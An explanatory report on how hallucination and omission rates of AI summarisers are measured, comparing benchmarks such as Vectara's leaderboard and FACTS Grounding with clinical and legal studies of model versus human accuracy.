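If two clinicians each say "yes" to 80 percent of questions, they would agree on 68 percent by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 80 percent, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. The median kappa for pairs of Ghent clinicians was 0.36, with a range of 0.07 to 0.56. A related measure for the whole group, which also took account of the type of error, was 0.22 for the content questions. Deschepper and colleagues note that kappa is lower when most answers are the same, so 0.36 doesn't mean the clinicians were nearly guessing. The clinicians' overall impressions of each summary were much more consistent.

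Some of the disagreement arose because clinicians interpreted the prompt's instruction to "show temporary medication" in different ways. In another case, a letter listed vitamin D on admission but not among the medicines at discharge, and the model wrote "unchanged". Some clinicians called that a hallucination and others didn't, and the letter doesn't contain enough information to decide.

Specialists in hallucination disagree too. In FaithBench, after annotators had discussed their differences, their agreement on clear cases was 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It fell to 0.58 when they also had to separate out the questionable cases. In the first round, agreement was sometimes no better than chance. Bao and colleagues say that even experienced people miss hallucinations.

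People may also apply a softer rule than the one they were given. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, looked at four widely used collections in which each summary has one human verdict, faithful or not. In principle, a single unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. The team had five LLM judges rate every sentence separately, then scored each summary by its worst sentence's rating (the strict rule) and by the average rating.

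For all five judges, the average matched human verdicts better than the strict rule in two of the collections. In the other two, it did so for three of the five judges, often by tiny margins. People seem to pass a summary when most of it is right.

Frequent mistakes by the judges would also produce the same pattern, because one mistaken "unfaithful" label ruins a summary's score under the strict rule but barely changes its average. Zhang and colleagues calculated how often the judges would have to be wrong to explain the pattern, and checked 492 sentences by hand. All five judges were accurate enough to rule this explanation out.

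More direct evidence comes from rereading the summaries. All five judges objected to at least one sentence in 2 to 40 percent of the summaries that people had passed as faithful, depending on the collection. An annotator rechecked 78 of the sentences that all five had flagged and confirmed that 61 were wrong. This is a small sample checked by one person, but 61 errors are far too many to attribute to overly strict judges.

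Developers rank detectors by how well they agree with human verdicts like these, so a detector that passes a summary with one bad sentence in ten could rank above one that flags that sentence.

### What an imperfect detector does to a rate

Two numbers describe a detector's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of bad summaries that it flags, and specificity is the share of good summaries that it passes. The rate it reports mixes real catches with false alarms:

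observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Even a detector with 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity, which is better than any in this section, would overstate the hallucination rate of a model that hallucinates in 2 percent of its summaries. Out of 1,000 summaries, 20 would contain hallucinations, and the detector would flag 18 of them. It would also flag 5 percent of the 980 good ones, which is 49. With 67 summaries flagged in total, the published rate would be 6.7 percent, more than three times the true rate, and nearly three quarters of the flagged summaries would be fine.

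The same detector is almost exactly right about a much worse model, measuring a true rate of 30 percent as 30.5 percent. The distortion is largest for the best models, and it also makes them look more alike. True rates of 1 and 3 percent are measured as 5.9 and 7.6 percent, which makes a threefold difference look minor.

Low sensitivity, by contrast, makes the reported hallucination rate too low. The two small judges in Vasilev's study caught two hallucinations out of nine, a sensitivity of about 22 percent. Even with no false alarms, a judge with that sensitivity would report a true rate of 10 percent as 2.2 percent.

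Anyone who knows both numbers can work backwards:

true rate = (observed rate − (1 − specificity)) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the documents and on the model that wrote the summaries. Values measured on short news stories may be wrong for forty-page contracts, which would make the correction wrong too.

### Why omissions are harder to count

A checker can look for unsupported claims by going through the summary, which is short and contains every claim that needs checking. Finding omissions requires going through the source with a list of the facts that matter.

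Even with such a list, it can be hard to tell whether a summary contains a particular fact, because the wording may be completely different or a general phrase may cover only half of the fact. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) try to avoid this problem by changing the source and leaving the summary as it is.

The method starts with one fact in the source, for example that nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well. A language model calculates how probable the finished summary is, given the source. The researchers then change "three quarters" to "two thirds" in the source and have the model recalculate the probability. It should fall if the summary mentions three quarters, because the summary now conflicts with the source, and should change little if the summary never mentioned the schools.

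In symbols, ℓ(S | X) is the average log-probability per token of summary S given source X, and X′ is the source with the altered fact:

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

A large Δ suggests that the summary includes the fact, and a Δ near zero suggests that the summary omits it. The result depends partly on which replacement the researchers pick, so they average Δ over up to three replacements.

The test used 80 pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair contained the chosen fact, and the other was the same summary with the fact removed. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that the method gives a random summary missing the fact a higher omission score than a random summary containing it. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the maximum is 1. The method scored between 0.76 and 0.83 when run with four open-weight models. The best method that only compared the summary's text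 with the fact scored 0.64.

Two control experiments suggest that the method responds to the right part of the source. The score fell to between 0.53 and 0.55 when the researchers mismatched the facts and the replacements, and was about 0.5 when they deleted an unrelated passage. Deleting the chosen fact worked about as well as replacing it, so the careful replacements may not be necessary.

Another control weakened the result more. The researchers reworded the fact without changing its meaning, which should not affect a measure of content, but the effect was quite large. After they subtracted it, the AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.62. Those adjusted scores come from the simpler version with one replacement per fact, so they should be compared with that version's original range of 0.71 to 0.78, not with 0.83. Much of what the method picks up is therefore a match in wording.

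Somebody must still choose the facts, and the sources in the test were excerpts of at most 3,500 characters, about a page of text.

### Vectara's old and new test sets

Vectara has run the most widely quoted league table of hallucination rates since 2023. Each model summarises the same set of articles, and HHEM classifies each summary as containing a hallucination or not. An August 2025 copy of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, based on the original set of about 1,000 articles, lists hallucination rates of 0.6 to 1.1 percent for the top models.

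In late 2025 the company replaced the articles, and rates rose sharply. The best model in its announcement, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had a rate of 3.3 percent. Gemini 3 Pro's was 13.6 percent, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10 percent. The same model could have a rate of about 1 percent on the old articles and 15 percent on the new ones.

Length accounts for part of this. The old articles were short. FaithBench took its passages from the old set, and half of them were between 106 and 380 words long. The new set has more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words. The new prompt limits a summary to a fifth of the original's length, so a summary of the longest articles can still run to nearly 5,000 words.

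Because a summary counts as wrong if it contains even one error, longer summaries fail more often even when the error rate per claim is the same. Suppose 0.2 percent of a model's claims are wrong and the errors are independent. A summary with 5 claims then has a 1 percent chance of containing an error, and one with 80 claims has a 15 percent chance. Real errors cluster, so the true effect is probably smaller, but length alone could produce a jump of this size.

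The new articles are also harder. Vectara classes about half of them as highly complex, such as a page from a chip manual about which pins set the start-up mode. Error rates were consistently higher for complex articles and tended to rise with length. Models may also have done better on the old set because they had seen its passages in training. Those passages came from existing research collections that developers could have used, whereas the new articles are not public.

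The detector, HHEM, can have raised very few false alarms on the old set, because more would have pushed the published rate above 0.6 percent. If the old figures were wrong, they were more likely too low, because HHEM missed hallucinations. On the new set, its errors could make the rates too high or too low. Vectara's announcement gives no sensitivity or specificity for HHEM on long technical articles, so nobody can use the formula to correct the new rates.

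FaithJudge is another test, with results for some slightly older models. GPT-4o had ranked first among the ten FaithBench models on Vectara's old table. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports a hallucination rate of 15.85 percent for GPT-4o, compared with 6.26 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.65 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. FaithJudge's rates aren't fully comparable with Vectara's because FaithJudge also covers question answering and turning data into text.

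### Why a small model can beat a frontier model

Gemini 3 Pro, Google's best model at the time, had four times the error rate of Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. One reason for this seemingly odd result is that the test counts true additions as errors. Vectara's prompt tells the model not to infer anything or use its own knowledge, and a more capable model has more knowledge to add. A sentence that correctly explains an abbreviation can count as an error, just as an invented number does.

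FaithBench provides some evidence for this, because its annotators marked benign additions separately. When only unwanted hallucinations were counted, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third among the ten models. When questionable and benign ones were included, it fell to seventh, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older and weaker model, rose from second to first.

Not all additions classed as benign are harmless in professional work. A lawyer may welcome an explanation of a technical term in a contract summary, but would not want the model to fill in the usual notice period when the contract doesn't specify one.

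The other likely reason is that a model can avoid errors by including less information, as in Santillana's race-strategy test. HHEM scores only what a summary contains, so a model can do well by copying a few sentences nearly word for word. Vectara publishes the average length of each model's summaries, which readers should check alongside the hallucination rate. It also publishes the share of articles each model summarised, since refusals don't count as hallucinations.

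Flash-Lite's result is good evidence for using the small model when a user needs a short summary that stays close to the text, but it is weak evidence about which model would summarise a patient's history more completely.

### Google's FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding, the part of Google's benchmark that deals with documents, has 1,719 tasks. Each gives the model a document of up to 32,000 tokens and asks it to do something such as summarise the text, answer a question about it or rewrite it. An answer passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support. Judges also fail answers that dodge the request. One such answer to a question about falling revenue was that the company "faced challenges in Q3", which is accurate but doesn't answer the question.

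Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest in Cheng and colleagues' paper, with 74.2 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9, GPT-5 69.6, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 62.1, most with a margin of error of about two points. GPT-5.1 scored 50.0, below both GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini (58.3). Newer and larger models don't reliably score higher here either, even though evasive answers count as failures. GPT-5.2 was leading with 76.17 percent by March 2026, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest.

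Scores were higher on the first version of the test. The leader had 83.6 percent when Google DeepMind (2024) launched it. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects benchmark scores, lists Gemini 2.5 Flash at 85.3 percent on the first version, 15 points above its score on the second. Both versions use the same tasks, but Google changed the judges and their prompt.

The effect of the change can be calculated from the paper's figures. Google compared candidate judges with human verdicts on 320 answers, and the published precision, recall and accuracy imply that people had passed 252 answers and failed 68.

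| Judge | Used in | Bad answers caught, of 68 | Good answers failed, of 252 | Score for the 320 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | first version | 10 | 3 | 96% |
| GPT-4o | first version | 20 | 29 | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | first version | 19 | 54 | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | second version | 33 | 42 | 77% |
| GPT-5 | second version | 46 | 69 | 64% |

FACTS averages its judges' scores. For these answers, the average would have been 86 percent with the old judges and is 70 percent with the new ones, while people scored them at 79 percent. The 16-point gap between the old and new judges is about as large as the drop in Gemini 2.5 Flash's score.

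The new judges catch far more bad answers, but together they also fail 22 percent of the good ones. At that rate, a model that never made an unsupported claim would score about 78 percent, so GPT-5.2's 76 would be close to the highest possible score. This reasoning has limits, because if the judges' error rates were the same for every model, one whose answers were all bad would still score 42 percent, yet OpenAI's o3 scored 36. Either the error rates vary between models or many of o3's answers failed for not addressing the request.

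GPT-5 may have judged some of the 69 "good answers failed" correctly. The human raters may have let single bad sentences through, as Zhang and colleagues found in other collections.

Two of the models tested by Cheng and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, also mark every answer, and they rank second and third in the paper's results for documents. The paper uses judges from different companies because models tend to favour their own output. Averaging the two judges' scores reduces that advantage but doesn't remove it, and Claude and Grok have no judge from their own companies.

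Even a perfect score would leave much professional work untested, because the task writers were told to avoid anything that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or logical reasoning.

### Google's AI Overviews

The AI Overviews above Google's search results are probably the machine summaries most people see most often, and three measurements of them give very different impressions.

Oumi, an AI company, tested how often Google's AI Overviews were correct by running 4,326 searches for the New York Times, using questions with short, known answers. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, 85 percent of the overviews were correct in October 2025 and 91 percent in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model.

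Oumi also checked whether the pages Google cited supported the claims in its overviews. About half of the overviews contained at least one fact that the cited pages didn't support, which can happen even when an overview answers the question correctly.

Other researchers counted by claim. They collected overviews for trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and split them into 98,020 claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0 percent of the claims.

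Half of all answers can contain an unsupported claim even if only one in nine claims lacks support. If each claim has an 11 percent chance of lacking support, and the chances are independent, an answer with six claims has a 50 percent chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. The two teams used different searches, so the close match between their figures is partly luck.

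## How accurate are summaries of patient records?

Hallucination rates in studies of medical summarisation range from 1.47 to 61.6 percent, according to Khoruzhaya and colleagues. That range is too wide to be much help to a doctor deciding whether to trust a summary. Some of the variation comes from how researchers count, as it did with Google's AI Overviews, and some from real differences between models, instructions and patient records.

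Few of the studies test how well their results hold at other hospitals. Of the 30 studies in a review cited by Khoruzhaya and colleagues, only two tested a model on data from institutions or patients not used in its development, and only one analysed the risk to patients.

### Epic's tool in seven hospitals

Epic Systems builds summary tools into its hospital record software. In August 2026, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues posted a preprint evaluating Epic's tool for inpatients. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes the results. The tool wrote 706 summaries for 445 stays in a seven-hospital system, and the researchers built a detector that split each summary into claims and checked them. They used 30 summaries to develop the detector and five to validate it. In the other 671, it flagged 11.79 percent of 40,452 claims as hallucinations, or about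 seven of the roughly 60 claims in an average summary.

Five summaries are very few for validating a detector. Physicians disagreed with it on only 9 of their 295 claims. If it did equally well on the remaining summaries, the true rate would be roughly 9 to 15 percent, depending on whether its mistakes were false alarms or misses. But claims from the same summary concern the same patient and notes, so these 295 claims are much weaker evidence than if each had come from a different summary. For example, if the detector does badly on long stays in intensive care, a sample of five could easily fail to show it.

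The detector flagged nearly one in eight of the tool's facts. Yesil Science goes too far in describing them all as fabricated, because a detector like this can also flag distortions and true claims for which it failed to find the evidence.

On average, the tool used only 5.8 percent of the notes available for a patient. Hospital notes repeat one another a great deal, and doctors often copy text from one day's note into the next, so this percentage is less worrying than it sounds. But a fact that appears only in an unused note can't reach the summary. Such omissions may be the tool's larger weakness, and the 11.79 percent figure doesn't count them.

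The researchers also had the tool generate some summaries twice, and the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9 percent of 385 pairs. Like the error-free rate, this is a strict standard, because a single added or missing fact makes a pair differ. If each of 60 claims had a 98.4 percent chance of staying the same, independently of the others, about 38 percent of pairs would match. The typical difference could therefore be just a fact or two, but the doctor might need one of those facts.

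Clinicians seem wary of the tool. In a survey, 97.8 percent found it easy to use, but only 45.9 percent felt comfortable relying on its output with little checking.

### The same model at 1.47 and 42 percent

The lowest rate in the range, 1.47 percent of sentences, comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4 wrote clinical notes from transcripts of 25 mock primary care consultations. It did this 18 times with different instructions or procedures, which produced 450 notes. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences.

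Williams and colleagues found hallucinations in 42 percent of GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits. Both teams used the June 2023 version of the model, so progress between versions can't explain the difference.

Most of the difference between the two studies' error rates disappears when errors are counted per document. Asgari's team found 191 hallucinations in 450 notes averaging 29 sentences, or 0.42 per note. Williams's reviewers found 48 in 100 summaries, or 0.48 per summary. They also listed ten errors as inaccuracies, which Asgari's team would have counted as hallucinations. Including those raises the rate to 0.58.

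| Evaluation | What the model summarised | Who checked | Published rate | Hallucinations per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | one mock consultation | doctors | 1.47% of sentences | 0.4 |
| Williams and colleagues | one emergency note | doctors | 42% of summaries | 0.5 |
| Epic's inpatient tool, as described by Yesil Science | notes on a hospital inpatient | a detector | 11.79% of claims | 7 |

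Epic's summaries had around 17 times as many hallucinations as Asgari's, and the difference in counting units does not explain the gap. At VeriFact's ratio of 2.2 claims per sentence, Asgari's 29 sentences would contain about 63 claims, close to the 60 in Epic's summaries, so the two kinds of summary were about equally long.

The detector may account for part of that gap, but the task was also much harder. A consultation transcript records one conversation, and the median emergency note in Williams's study was only about 800 words. A hospital stay produces notes by many people over many days. Those notes may disagree, and some of their facts will be out of date by the time the patient goes home.

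Accuracy also depends on the choice of model. In the thrombectomy study, Eminovic and colleagues reported hallucination rates of 23 to 25 percent for four small models, each of which had only one report to summarise.

The instructions given to a model also affect how many errors it makes. One of Asgari's procedures had GPT-4 extract a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note. It produced 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions in 25 notes. The best procedure, using the same model and consultations, produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions. Asgari and colleagues were refining prompts for their own product and scored each new prompt on the consultations they had used to improve it, so the best procedure would probably do somewhat worse on new patients.

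Some additions also count as errors only under a strict definition. GPT-4 often added follow-up instructions or advice on when to return to the emergency department, and Williams and colleagues say that much of this was appropriate for the patient even though it wasn't in the note. When they stopped counting these additions and filled-in blacked-out text as errors, the share of error-free summaries rose from 33 to 47 percent.

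Disregarding all the additions seems too generous. Standard advice to come back if a fever develops is harmless, but in 11 cases the model gave details of specialist follow-up that nobody had arranged. The patient's own doctor might read that and assume a neurologist was already dealing with the problem.

### What the summaries leave out

Asgari's reviewers found 1,712 omissions, an average of 3.8 per note and nine times the number of hallucinations. The published omission rate is only 3.45 percent because the team divided by all 49,590 transcript sentences across the 18 runs, including greetings, repetition and half-finished questions that don't belong in a medical note. If a third of the sentences contained something worth recording, the model would have omitted about 10 percent of those sentences.

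In the emergency summaries, GPT-4 most often omitted information from the physical examination, doing so in 20 percent of cases. The omissions included a heart murmur and a cut on a patient's left side. One summary left out a report of a suspicious injury.

*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* looked at an earlier Epic tool for clinics and emergency departments. Ten physicians at UC San Diego Health tried it in August and September 2024 and commented on 147 summaries. They praised the summaries in 71 comments, reported missing information in 46, and reported hallucinations or other wrong information in five.

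The physicians commented on whatever they noticed, so these numbers are not error rates. A doctor can spot a hallucination only by opening the notes or already knowing the patient, so the five reported may be an undercount. The tool also ran on a model that was already old at the time, the original GPT-4 from March 2023, which had a limit of 8,192 tokens for the notes and summary together. Technical problems such as this limit were the subject of 27 comments, and one physician complained that the limit had restricted a summary to two notes.

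One summary did not mention that the patient was having tests before a possible kidney transplant. A larger window would not have fixed this, because the information was in one of the notes that the tool had summarised.

Stanford's pilot gives a better idea of what a newer model can do. Its researchers built MedAgentBrief, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft a summary of each patient's hospital stay every night. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, the model wrote a first draft from the admission history, the physical examination and the latest note. It then revised the draft using the notes in date order, checked it and added citations. The pilot ran for ten weeks from August 2025 with 11 physicians in a 24-bed unit. The physicians used the drafts in 57 percent of 384 discharges.

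The Stanford physicians gave feedback on 100 summaries and reported omissions in 25 percent, inaccuracies in 20 percent and hallucinations in 2 percent. In the emergency study, 47 percent of GPT-4's summaries had omissions, 10 percent had inaccuracies and 42 percent had hallucinations. Hallucinations therefore seem to have become rare, while omissions and inaccuracies remained common. The comparison is rough, because Williams's reviewers searched each summary section by section, while the Stanford physicians were busy treating patients. Physicians who had used a draft also had more reason to comment on it than those who had ignored it.

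According to TechTarget, the omitted material was mostly plans for stable chronic conditions, uncertainty about the diagnosis, and details that the draft mentioned but did not stress enough. The uncertainty is probably the most important, because if a team is still weighing two diagnoses and the summary gives only one, the next doctor may stop looking for the other.

### How serious the errors are

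Asgari's reviewers called an error major if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. These critical errors made up 84 of the 191 hallucinations (44 percent) and 286 of the 1,712 omissions (17 percent).

The team concludes that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm. This is true when comparing one hallucination with one omission, but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. In total, the 450 notes contained 370 major errors, or about 0.8 per note, which the 1.47 percent figure alone does not show.

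Major hallucinations appeared most often in the plan, the part of a note that tells colleagues and patients what to do next. Nearly a third of all hallucinations contradicted something said in the consultation. These contradictions worried Asgari and colleagues most, because a reader who wasn't there can't tell which version is right.

Williams's team reports much milder errors. Of about 120 errors in GPT-4's summaries, only three scored 4 or more on the seven-point scale, where 4 means a potential for permanent harm. One summary described the migraine as a likely stroke, another left out that staff had called a stroke alert, and a third left out a measurement of the patient's eye pressure.

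The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because their thresholds for severity differ. An error that could lead to additional treatment scores only 2 on Williams's scale, but Asgari's reviewers would call it major because it changes how doctors manage the patient. So 44 percent of hallucinations can be major in Asgari's study while the average harm score in Williams's is 0.57 out of 7.

In the Stanford pilot, physicians judged that 88 of the 100 summaries had no potential for harm if left unedited. They rated one as likely to cause moderate harm and none as likely to cause severe harm. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* reports that 21 had potential for mild harm, but the ratings would then total 110, so the correct number is probably 11.

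In the moderate case, the draft correctly stated that the patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It did not mention that a nine-day course of treatment was already complete, or that the tablets were to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition, so a reader would naturally assume that the tablets continued the treatment. Independent reviewers later decided that the summary posed no risk.

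These ratings are reassuring, but the physicians who gave them knew the patients, so they could fill in gaps that a family doctor reading the summary could not. A sample of 100 summaries is also too small to rule out rare but dangerous errors. When none of 100 summaries contains such an error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. A large hospital can discharge more than 1,000 patients a week, so that rate would mean about 30 dangerous summaries a week.

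A single wrong word can also be a serious error. A physician in San Diego noticed that a summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, as moderate when the cardiologist's note had described it as severe. Doctors often replace a severely narrowed valve but usually monitor a moderately narrowed one.

### How doctors' own summaries compare

Doctors also make errors and omissions, so a model's error rate means little without theirs. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study that used the same collection of mock consultations, in which notes written by people averaged one error and four omissions each. GPT-4's notes averaged 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions across all 18 runs, and the procedure with no major omissions averaged about 2.2 minor ones per note. These figures support the team's claim that its best notes had fewer errors than human ones, although different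 people counted the errors and omissions in the two studies and may have applied different rules.

The largest direct comparison comes from the university hospital in Groningen. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 Dutch discharge summaries that doctors had written in April 2025 with unedited versions generated by another Epic tool, which ran on GPT-4o. Two clinicians rated both versions of each summary from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which.

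The doctors' summaries scored higher for completeness, with a median of 5.0 against 4.5 for the model's. The model's summaries scored half a point higher for conciseness, averaging 124 words against the doctors' 204. Both had a median of 5.0 for correctness and a median total of 14 out of 15.

The model's worst summaries were worse than the doctors', although the median totals were equal. A median stays the same however bad the worst few summaries are. Both clinicians said they would trust the doctor's summary for routine use in 95.5 percent of cases, and the model's in 85.3 percent. They both rejected nine of the model's summaries and none of the doctors'. Twenty of the model's summaries scored 2 or less for completeness, and half of those left out the clinical course, meaning what had happened to the patient in hospital.

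Mehri and colleagues also report that the raters identified no hallucinations. This is weak evidence, because the raters did not have the patients' full records. They could notice a medically implausible statement or a conflict between the two versions, but they could not tell a plausible wrong dose from the right one. The correctness scores have the same problem. The comparison also excludes the six cases in which the tool failed to produce a summary.

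In another blinded comparison, physicians rated GPT-4o's summaries higher than those written by doctors. Emergency physicians often open their notes with one sentence on who the patient is, the relevant history and the reason for the visit. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) compared 99 of these sentences with versions that GPT-4o wrote from the records of an earlier hospital stay. On a five-point scale, the model's sentences averaged 4.18 for accuracy and the doctors' averaged 3.40. The model's sentences also scored higher for completeness (3.69 versus 3.25) and usefulness (3.88 versus 3.21).

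Golchini and colleagues treat the differences as upper limits because the study's design gave the model an advantage. The raters judged both sentences against the old notes that the model had been able to use. The treating doctor had also talked to the patient, so anything learned at the bedside could look like an invention. When asked which sentence they preferred overall, the raters chose the model's in 50 cases and the doctor's in 38, a gap that could be due to chance.

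Some of the doctors' errors were probably real. One rater preferred the model's sentence because it had not invented any medical history. In another case, both the doctor and the model reported a blood clot in the brain. Doctors had suspected one at first, but the final scan did not appear to show it. An early suspicion can stay in the notes long after the team has dropped it and mislead a hurried person as easily as a model.

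GPT-4o also made timing errors in its first attempts, presenting long-standing conditions as new complaints and assigning old test results to the current visit. Giving it three similar cases as examples greatly reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* found the opposite for the notes that emergency doctors write when another team takes over a patient. Physicians' notes scored 4.90 for correctness and 4.50 for patient safety, while the model's scored 4.52 and 4.06. This may be because a handoff note describes a visit the doctor has just managed, whereas the one-line summary depends on old records that a busy doctor may only have skimmed.

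In most other comparisons, models did about as well as experts or better. Khoruzhaya and colleagues cite a study in which the model's summaries were as good as the experts' in 45 percent of cases and better in 36 percent. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians edited drafts to meet a quality standard, changing 31.5 percent of the text in the model's drafts and 44.8 percent in those written by other physicians.

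A doctor and a model can also miss different things. April Liang, a Stanford physician who co-wrote the pilot study, told the university that one of the model's drafts had highlighted a patient's anaemia. The anaemia had little to do with the hospital stay, but the patient's regular doctor needed to know about it, and Liang had not been fully aware of such details.

### Extracting facts for a registry

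The human advantage is much clearer in extraction. Hospitals send data on heart procedures to national registries, and trained staff called abstractors search each patient's record for answers to a long list of questions. Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested language models on this work in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*. They used the older Claude Haiku 3.5 for the simpler questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the harder ones. Sonnet 4.6 is much newer than the models in most of the summary studies.

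The main test covered 232 questions and 25 patients. Some questions did not apply to every patient, so there were 4,214 answers in total. For each question, the models received the registry's official definition and only the kinds of documents that abstractors had chosen as relevant, so the task was easier than searching a whole record.

The models' answers matched the reference standard exactly in 87 percent of cases and partly in 2 percent. They were wrong in 9 percent, and the models gave no answer in 1 percent. Two certified abstractors, working separately, agreed with each other about 98 percent of the time. With about 169 questions per patient, that means roughly 15 wrong answers per patient from the models and three or four disagreements per patient between the abstractors.

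The 98 percent slightly overstates the abstractors' accuracy. They also set the reference answers, by discussing the questions on which they had disagreed, so a mistake that both of them made would count as correct. Still, shared mistakes would have to be very common to explain a gap this large. Carta Healthcare conducted the study using its own abstractors, and all four authors work for the company or advise it.

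Models come close to doctors at writing summaries but fall well behind abstractors here. One likely reason is that doctors write discharge summaries in a hurry, among many other duties, and with a lot of freedom over what to include, while abstractors are specialists who work from written definitions and have only one job.

The 87 percent averages scores on very different questions. The models scored 96.1 percent on whether a patient had received a drug or had a particular event, and 62.0 percent on when events had happened. They answered every question about diabetes and high blood pressure correctly, but only 68 percent of those about whether the patient had ever had a heart attack. They scored 12 percent on why the patient had come to the catheterisation laboratory, where doctors examine and treat the heart's arteries.

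The timing figure covers only four questions. The models scored 20 percent on the date and time of arrival and 60 percent on the date and time of discharge, so the other two must have averaged about 84 percent. Matheson and colleagues note that the ambulance handoff, triage note, nursing record and bill may each give a different time. The 20 percent score suggests that the models kept choosing the wrong one, and a clearer rule about which time to use might fix this. GPT-4o's confusion of old and current events in the one-line summaries may be related, since both tasks require putting scattered notes in order.

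Accuracy was also lower on questions that applied to few patients. The average was 91.5 percent across the 157 questions with at least 20 answers and 84.0 percent across all 232, so the 75 rarer questions averaged about 68 percent. The individual scores for those 75 are unreliable because each question had few answers, but a hospital that looked only at the overall rate would miss the lower accuracy on rarer questions.

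A smaller study in cancer care reached a similar overall figure. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* describes a model that filled in 61 fields per patient from the notes of people who had received radiotherapy. In a test set of ten patients, 83.8 percent of fields matched the reference and 8.6 percent had a different value. The rest were presumably blank in either the model's output or the reference.

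Matheson's team had told the models to answer only when confident, which could have left the doubtful cases for a person to check. This did little good, as the models declined to answer the timing questions only 4.9 percent of the time, and more than a third of the answers they did give were wrong. The type of question was a much better sign of likely error than whether a model declined to answer. Questions about timing or clinical interpretation made up 17 percent of the 157 common questions but 12 of the 18 with accuracy below 80 percent.

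## How accurate are the models on legal documents?

Specialist abstractors were clearly more accurate than the models in heart registry work, but lawyers have done less well against software. In the best-known comparison, at least one product matched or beat the lawyers on five of seven tasks, although the scoring favoured long answers and the lawyers wrote short ones.

### The Vals Legal AI Report

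Vals AI's February 2025 report compared lawyers with four products: CoCounsel (Thomson Reuters), Vincent AI (vLex), Oliver (Vecflow) and Harvey Assistant (Harvey). Law firms, mostly large American ones, supplied the questions, documents and reference answers. Some documents were 100 to 900 pages long. Vals AI divided each reference answer into separate points, called checks, and an LLM judge passed or failed each response on one check at a time.

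For the human baseline, a legal services company found "average" independent lawyers with the right skills. They got the same documents and instructions as the software and had two weeks to answer. They thought the work came from an ordinary client.

| Task | Questions | Checks | Lawyers | Best product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 30 | 204 | 71.1% | Harvey, 75.1% |
| Questions about a document | 30 | 77 | 70.1% | Harvey, 94.8% |
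| Summarisation | 20 | 197 | 50.3% | CoCounsel, 77.2% |
| Redlining (marking changes to a contract) | 20 | 69 | 79.7% | Harvey, 65.0% |
| Questions about a court transcript | 30 | 54 | 53.7% | Harvey, 77.8% |
| Chronologies | 10 | 118 | 80.2% | Harvey, 80.2% |
| Research in US company filings | 100 | 100 | 70.1% | Oliver, 55.2% |

Harvey's redlining score is uncertain because the report's text gives 59.4 percent instead of 65.0. Only 59.4 percent corresponds to a whole number of the 69 checks. The lawyers scored highest on that task with either figure.

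Harvey's four-point lead in extraction could easily be chance, because each of the two scores has a standard error of 3.2 points. The 27-point gap in summarisation is far too large to be chance.

Extraction accuracy also varied widely between questions, which the average doesn't show. Every product correctly extracted an assignment clause, which was the section headed "Assignment". But no product found all three warranty disclaimers in another contract. A lawyer who receives two genuine disclaimers has no reason to suspect a third, and the third might be the one that covers the service the client is buying. Vals AI advises treating such output as a starting point.

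The lawyers weren't reliably thorough either. On the long question about three credit agreements, they got 39.2 percent of the values right, about the same as Vincent AI and Harvey and well below CoCounsel's 61.7 percent. The lawyers and CoCounsel found the "most favored nation" clause that never used the phrase, but the other three products missed it. In Artificial Lawyer's *‘Missed-MFN-Gate’ and AI Contract Review* (2025), a commentator with more than a decade in AI contract review called that clause "pretty standard" and was troubled that the products missed it.

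### Why the lawyers' summaries scored so low

The lawyers' score of 50.3 percent means that their summaries contained about 99 of the 197 points on the law firms' lists, not that half of what they wrote was wrong. The lawyers tended to give the shortest answers, and Vals AI found that longer answers generally scored higher. Vals AI suggests that the lawyers may have been brief because nobody told them who would read the work or what it was for.

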